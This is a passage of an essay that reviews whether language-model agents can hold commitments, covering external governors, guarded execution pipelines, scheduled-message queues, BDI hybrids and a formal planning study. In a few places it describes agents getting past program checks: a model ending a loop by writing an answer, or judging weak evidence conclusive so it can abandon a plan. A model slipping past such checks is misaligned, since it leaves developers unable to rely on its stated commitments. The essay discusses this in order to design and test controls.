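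An executor would carry out the rewrite because it does not choose the steps. Oota and colleagues enforced some of their plans in roughly this way. A BDI interpreter would also carry out the rewrite unless one of its rules triggered reconsideration.

### What a to-do list leaves out

Fan and Lan argue that a task field, such as a to-do list entry, is not by itself a commitment in the BDI sense. The system must also record why the commitment still stands and which event would allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it.

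Suppose the coding agent's list contains "Rewrite the rounding function: in progress", and the entry later disappears. The model may have found that the function was correct. It may also have switched to the other fix for no good reason, or left the entry out by mistake when it rewrote the list. The list looks the same in each case, so the developer can't tell from it whether the agent had a good reason to drop the step.

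Fan and Lan propose a fuller intention record. The next table applies it to the invoice repair:

| Part of the record | In a typical to-do list? | Invoice repair |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sometimes | Make the invoice total correct |
| Rationale | Rarely | The rounding function probably adds the extra cent |
| Plan | Yes | Write the test, rewrite the function, run the suite |
| Condition for continuing | No | The total is still wrong and the function is still the main suspect |
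| Reconsideration triggers | No | Evidence that the function is sound, or that the tax reports use it |
| Authority | No | The developer can cancel the repair; the agent can only change the method |
| Termination status | Partly, as "completed" | Open, achieved or abandoned |

Codex's update_plan tool lets the model attach an explanation, which could serve as the rationale. But filling in the other fields as well would not be enough to give the agent a commitment. If the model can write "reconsider only if the function proves sound" and then delete the entry when that condition has not been met, the condition is only more text in the context.

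Fan and Lan therefore give the final say to a governor, a program outside the model:

*p* = LLM(*w*, *i*, *q*)

*a* = *G*(*x*, *p*)

The model reads the current working material *w*, the active intention *i* and any failure *q* that the agent is recovering from, then outputs a proposal *p*. The governor *G* compares the proposal with the whole stored state *x* and selects an authorised action *a*. If the model proposed dropping the rewrite because rounding at the end looked neater, the governor would reject the proposal, since neatness is not one of the triggers for dropping it.

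They offer this as a hypothesis to test and name ways it could fail, such as the agent keeping a stale commitment or switching back and forth between methods. Their point about task fields seems right, but it applies only to the list. A model might follow sensible release conditions that nobody wrote down, as people do, and the agent could then have a commitment that is not on its to-do list.

### Guarded plans and postponed messages

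Nowaczyk proposes a "guarded execution pipeline", which is similar to a governor. Once the system adopts a plan, it works through the steps and checks each one until a reconsideration trigger fires, such as new evidence, a violated precondition or a risk above the permitted limit.

He illustrates this with an imagined agent that manages the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a planner (often a language model) produces the hypothesis that recent fast charging has unbalanced the battery cells. It then produces a plan to fetch detailed temperature maps, run a simulation and, if the risk is high enough, limit the vehicle's power and arrange a service stop. A tool router turns each step into a specific call. An execution gateway then checks the call's parameters and preconditions, and runs the simulation before any command reaches the vehicle. If a check fails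 or the evidence conflicts, a supervisor halts the process and alerts a person.

In a pipeline like this, a stray comment in a log file can't redirect the agent unless it fires a trigger. Choosing the triggers is difficult because a program can easily check a precondition such as "the file exists", but new evidence is harder to recognise. In the invoice case, the new test fails as the plan expects, so a program that checks only whether the test passes would miss the sign in the test's output that the error arises earlier. To catch that sign, the pipeline would need a purpose-written check or another call to a model.

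*Proactive AI* applies similar controls to messages that a chatbot plans to send later. Its program stores two kinds of future action. A Send action contains the wording of a message, while a Reconsider action contains only a time when the model will decide whether to write anything. Each action also has a reason and a status. For example, a user mentions an interview, and the model schedules a good-luck message for the next morning. If the user then says the interview is off, the model is given this news along with the pending message and can cancel the message.

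The model proposes what to do, and the program accepts the proposal only if it deals with every action that has come due. Let *D* be the set of due actions, *A* the actions the model approves, and *R* the pending actions it cancels, rewrites or postpones. The program requires

*A* ⊆ *D*, *A* ∩ *R* = ∅ and *D* ⊆ *A* ∪ *R*.

The model can approve only actions that are due, can't both approve and revise the same action, and can't leave out a due action. If the user sends another message while the model is planning, the program discards the proposal and prompts the model again.

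These rules would prevent one kind of forgetting, because the model has to deal with each action when its time comes. But they don't make the model persist, because it can cancel any pending message for any reason. It also has to reconsider every message before sending it, which makes this a very cautious design. By Fan and Lan's standard, the queue records why an action is there but not which events may end it.

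The program does enforce one requirement, a limit on how long the agent can stay silent, if the user has turned it on. Once the deadline has passed, the program rejects any plan that sends nothing, provided the contact rules allow a message. This enforces the user's setting, not a decision the model made. *Proactive AI* demonstrates its prototype with a single illustrative conversation, which can't show how well the model judges when to cancel.

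### BDI agents that use a model for plans or language

In a BDI hybrid, the interpreter keeps the intentions and calls a language model for particular jobs, such as writing plans. Most BDI systems choose among plans that exist before the agent starts, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025). *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentSpeak so that an agent can get new plans from a language model, and assesses the quality of plans from different models. This makes the agent more adaptable, but a good plan is no evidence that the agent will keep to it, because that still depends on the interpreter.

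Other hybrids use the model only for conversation. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes an agent for child-helpline training in which a model handles the language and a rule-based framework controls the scenario. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes a more general system that lets people talk to existing BDI agents without rewriting them.

In their example, a user asks an agent named Giacomo to build a house. A go-between agent asks Giacomo for its beliefs and the events its plans respond to, then finds the one closest to the user's sentence. A language model uses this match to turn the sentence into a formal message. Giacomo receives the message as if another agent had sent it, and its own program holds an auction among building companies. The model then translates Giacomo's replies into ordinary language.

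Gatti and colleagues call the BDI agent an "intentional brain" and the language model a "language actuator". If their BDI agent Giacomo is committed to getting the house built, the language model does not contribute to that commitment, because Giacomo would follow the same rules if the request had come from another program.

The model can still mistranslate, giving Giacomo the wrong goal or the user a false account of what Giacomo intends. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Let Me Talk to You!*, lists distortion of the agent's intent among the drawbacks of combining the two technologies. Cancelling a request could also be awkward. The paper describes five types of message, including one that asks an agent to achieve something but none that simply withdraws a request. The user would have to tell Giacomo some new fact, such as that nobody wants the house any more, and hope that Giacomo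 has a plan for responding to it.

### The Utah agent, step by step

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026), from the University of Utah, describes an agent in which the model has a much larger role. The model extracts the beliefs, formulates the intention, and writes and carries out the plans. "Self-aware" here means only that the prompts explain how the program will use each output.

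Their running example is a question about the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge: how many thousand hours would he need to run from the Earth to the Moon at his record pace? The agent works through seven phases:

1. **Perceive.** The model extracts a desire (to calculate the time) and some beliefs. Some beliefs concern the particular question, and others the type of problem, such as "task requires computing a ratio".
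2. **Formalize.** The model turns the desire into an intention with a test for success. Here the test is that the agent has a belief named "final_answer". The program stores the intention.
3. **Deliberate.** The model looks for a suitable plan in a library. If it finds none, it writes one: look up the pace, look up the distance, divide, round and report. Each step has its own test.
4. **Execute.** The program starts each step once the steps it depends on are complete. The model carries out the step, using web search, file reading or a command line.
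5. **Verify.** The program checks the step's test and ignores the model's own claim of success. For about 90% of tests, it only has to check whether a belief with a certain name exists. The rest go to a logic program or another model call. If the test fails, the agent returns to phase 3 with the beliefs it has gathered.
6. **Satisfy.** The program checks the intention's test in the same way. If the intention is not yet satisfied, the agent plans again, up to a set number of cycles.
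7. **Review.** After every few intentions, the model decides which plans in the library to keep, refine or remove.

This agent can drop a plan without dropping the intention behind it, because the program stores them separately. When a look-up fails, the model writes a new plan for the same intention. But the published loop ends only when the agent succeeds or runs out of cycles. It has no test for whether the goal has become impossible and no step for reconsidering the intention. The agent therefore resembles Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, with a limit on the number of cycles.

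The test for success is also weak. Lawton and colleagues are right that checking for a named belief uses no tokens and "cannot be hallucinated", but the model can still hallucinate the belief itself. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723, when the right answer was 17. Either speed would pass the test "the speed is known". The program also leaves the loop as soon as a step's output contains a final answer, so the model can end the intention by writing one.

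The opposite error also occurs when the model completes a step but stores the result under an unexpected name. The program finds no belief with the right name, treats the step as a failure and has the model plan again. The agent can thus drop a good plan only because a result was mislabelled.

Lawton and colleagues ran the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, using the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In one run, the agent had up to three attempts at each question, and a model refined the plan after each wrong answer. It got seven questions right (13.2%), six on the first attempt. With a single attempt, it got five right (9.4%), whether it started with an empty plan library or with the 52 plans from the three-attempt run. People score about 95% on these questions, and early systems based on GPT-4 scored about 30%. Lawton and colleagues blame the agent's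 low scores mostly on unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools, since it often searched the web when it should have opened a file.

This evaluation measured the accuracy of answers, not commitment. Nobody cancelled a question halfway through or offered the agent a tempting alternative. The evaluation also didn't compare the agent with an ordinary agent loop on the same model, so the scores don't show whether the BDI structure helped. Lawton and colleagues report that stored plans improved the reasoning in places. For instance, with a plan from the earlier run, the agent answered the Kipchoge question with 16.95, a near miss. But the earlier run included the same question, so this shows that the agent can reuse a plan, not that the plan works for new questions.

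### Formal tests of planning claims

Developers also say that many agents without a plan store can plan and correct their own actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked these claims on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden formal description determined which actions were possible and whether the agent could reach the goal. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

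In the offline version, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online version, an agent acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but one impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had the best offline result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks. GPT-4o also had the best online result, 40%, using an ordinary loop of thought, action and observation. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks, and the agents inspected the situation immediately before only 7.3% of their actions.

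The online agents could have done at least as well as the offline planners by writing the whole plan first and then carrying it out. If the shortest solution takes ten actions, the agent is allowed 30 calls to the environment and needs only 15, with four to read the task, ten to act and one to submit. By this argument, such a planner with an executor would have beaten the agents that chose one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this result without building the agent. The result also depends on nothing changing except through the agent's own actions, so that a finished plan never goes out of date. Bold agents did well in the slow versions of the Tileworld for much the same reason.

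The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from a single task. They called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these results with Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent should drop an intention it believes it can't achieve. But the systems apparently seldom believed a task was impossible, so they weren't breaking the rule.

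A plan store would not have fixed this problem, because it can't release an impossible goal until something detects that the goal is impossible. One agent design used a second call to the same model to review each proposed action, and it recognised none of the unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend an independent validator that blocks impossible actions, though they leave open whether agents would recover after a block. A validator also needs a formal description of the task, which is easy to write for a stack of blocks but rarely available for a bug in a shop's software.

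The study tested prompting methods designed for models without training in long reasoning, so the researchers chose four older models of that kind. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### Can the system have a commitment that the model lacks?

The Utah agent shows why one might say that an explicit plan store gives an agent commitments. Its program keeps the intention while plans are replaced, and it decides when the loop ends. The program also works with models from different providers. If one model wrote the plan and another carried it out, the intention would outlast each model's part and belong to neither. A BDI agent can also be committed without every component being committed. In the classical control loop, for example, the function that writes plans has no intentions of its own.

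A critic can reply that the model still largely determines what the agent does with a stored plan. Fan and Lan point out that agents often store their plans in natural language, "whose meaning depends on a later model call". In a classical BDI program, a step such as `rewrite(rounding_function)` runs the same code every time. A hybrid may store "rewrite the function that rounds prices", and a later call might produce a one-line patch or a whole new library.

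The program may also rely on the model to judge whether a release condition holds. For example, the program might allow the agent to drop the rewrite only if there is evidence that the function is sound. If the model's outputs now favour the other fix, it could describe weak evidence as conclusive, and the program would then allow the agent to drop the plan. Bădică and colleagues contrast the "Glass Box" of older rule-based systems, whose reasoning developers can trace, with the "Black Box" of a language model. In a hybrid, developers can read the release rule but can't trace how the model judged that its condition was met.

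A defender of the hybrid can answer part of this well, because Cohen and Levesque's definition concerns what the agent believes, and beliefs can be false. A robot that stops fetching a beer because a faulty sensor reports an empty fridge was still committed to fetching it. Similarly, a simple mistake by the model about the rounding function doesn't show that the system lacked commitment. It would count more against commitment if the model's judgment of the evidence depended on how attractive the other fix was. The check would then amount to a fresh choice between the two fixes, and the stored plan would not protect the earlier choice.

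An experimenter could test for this by showing the model the same evidence about the rounding function in every run and mentioning a neater alternative in only half of them. If the model declared the function sound in 5% of runs without the alternative and 40% of runs with it, the release condition would be doing little to hold the model to its plan. A developer could reduce the problem by using a separate call to ask whether the condition is met, giving the model the condition and the evidence but not the alternative.

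A program can also make some release decisions without the model. It can detect that the developer has pressed "cancel", or search the code to see whether the tax reports call the rounding function. The system's commitment then holds regardless of the model's output, but only for the conditions that someone listed in advance.
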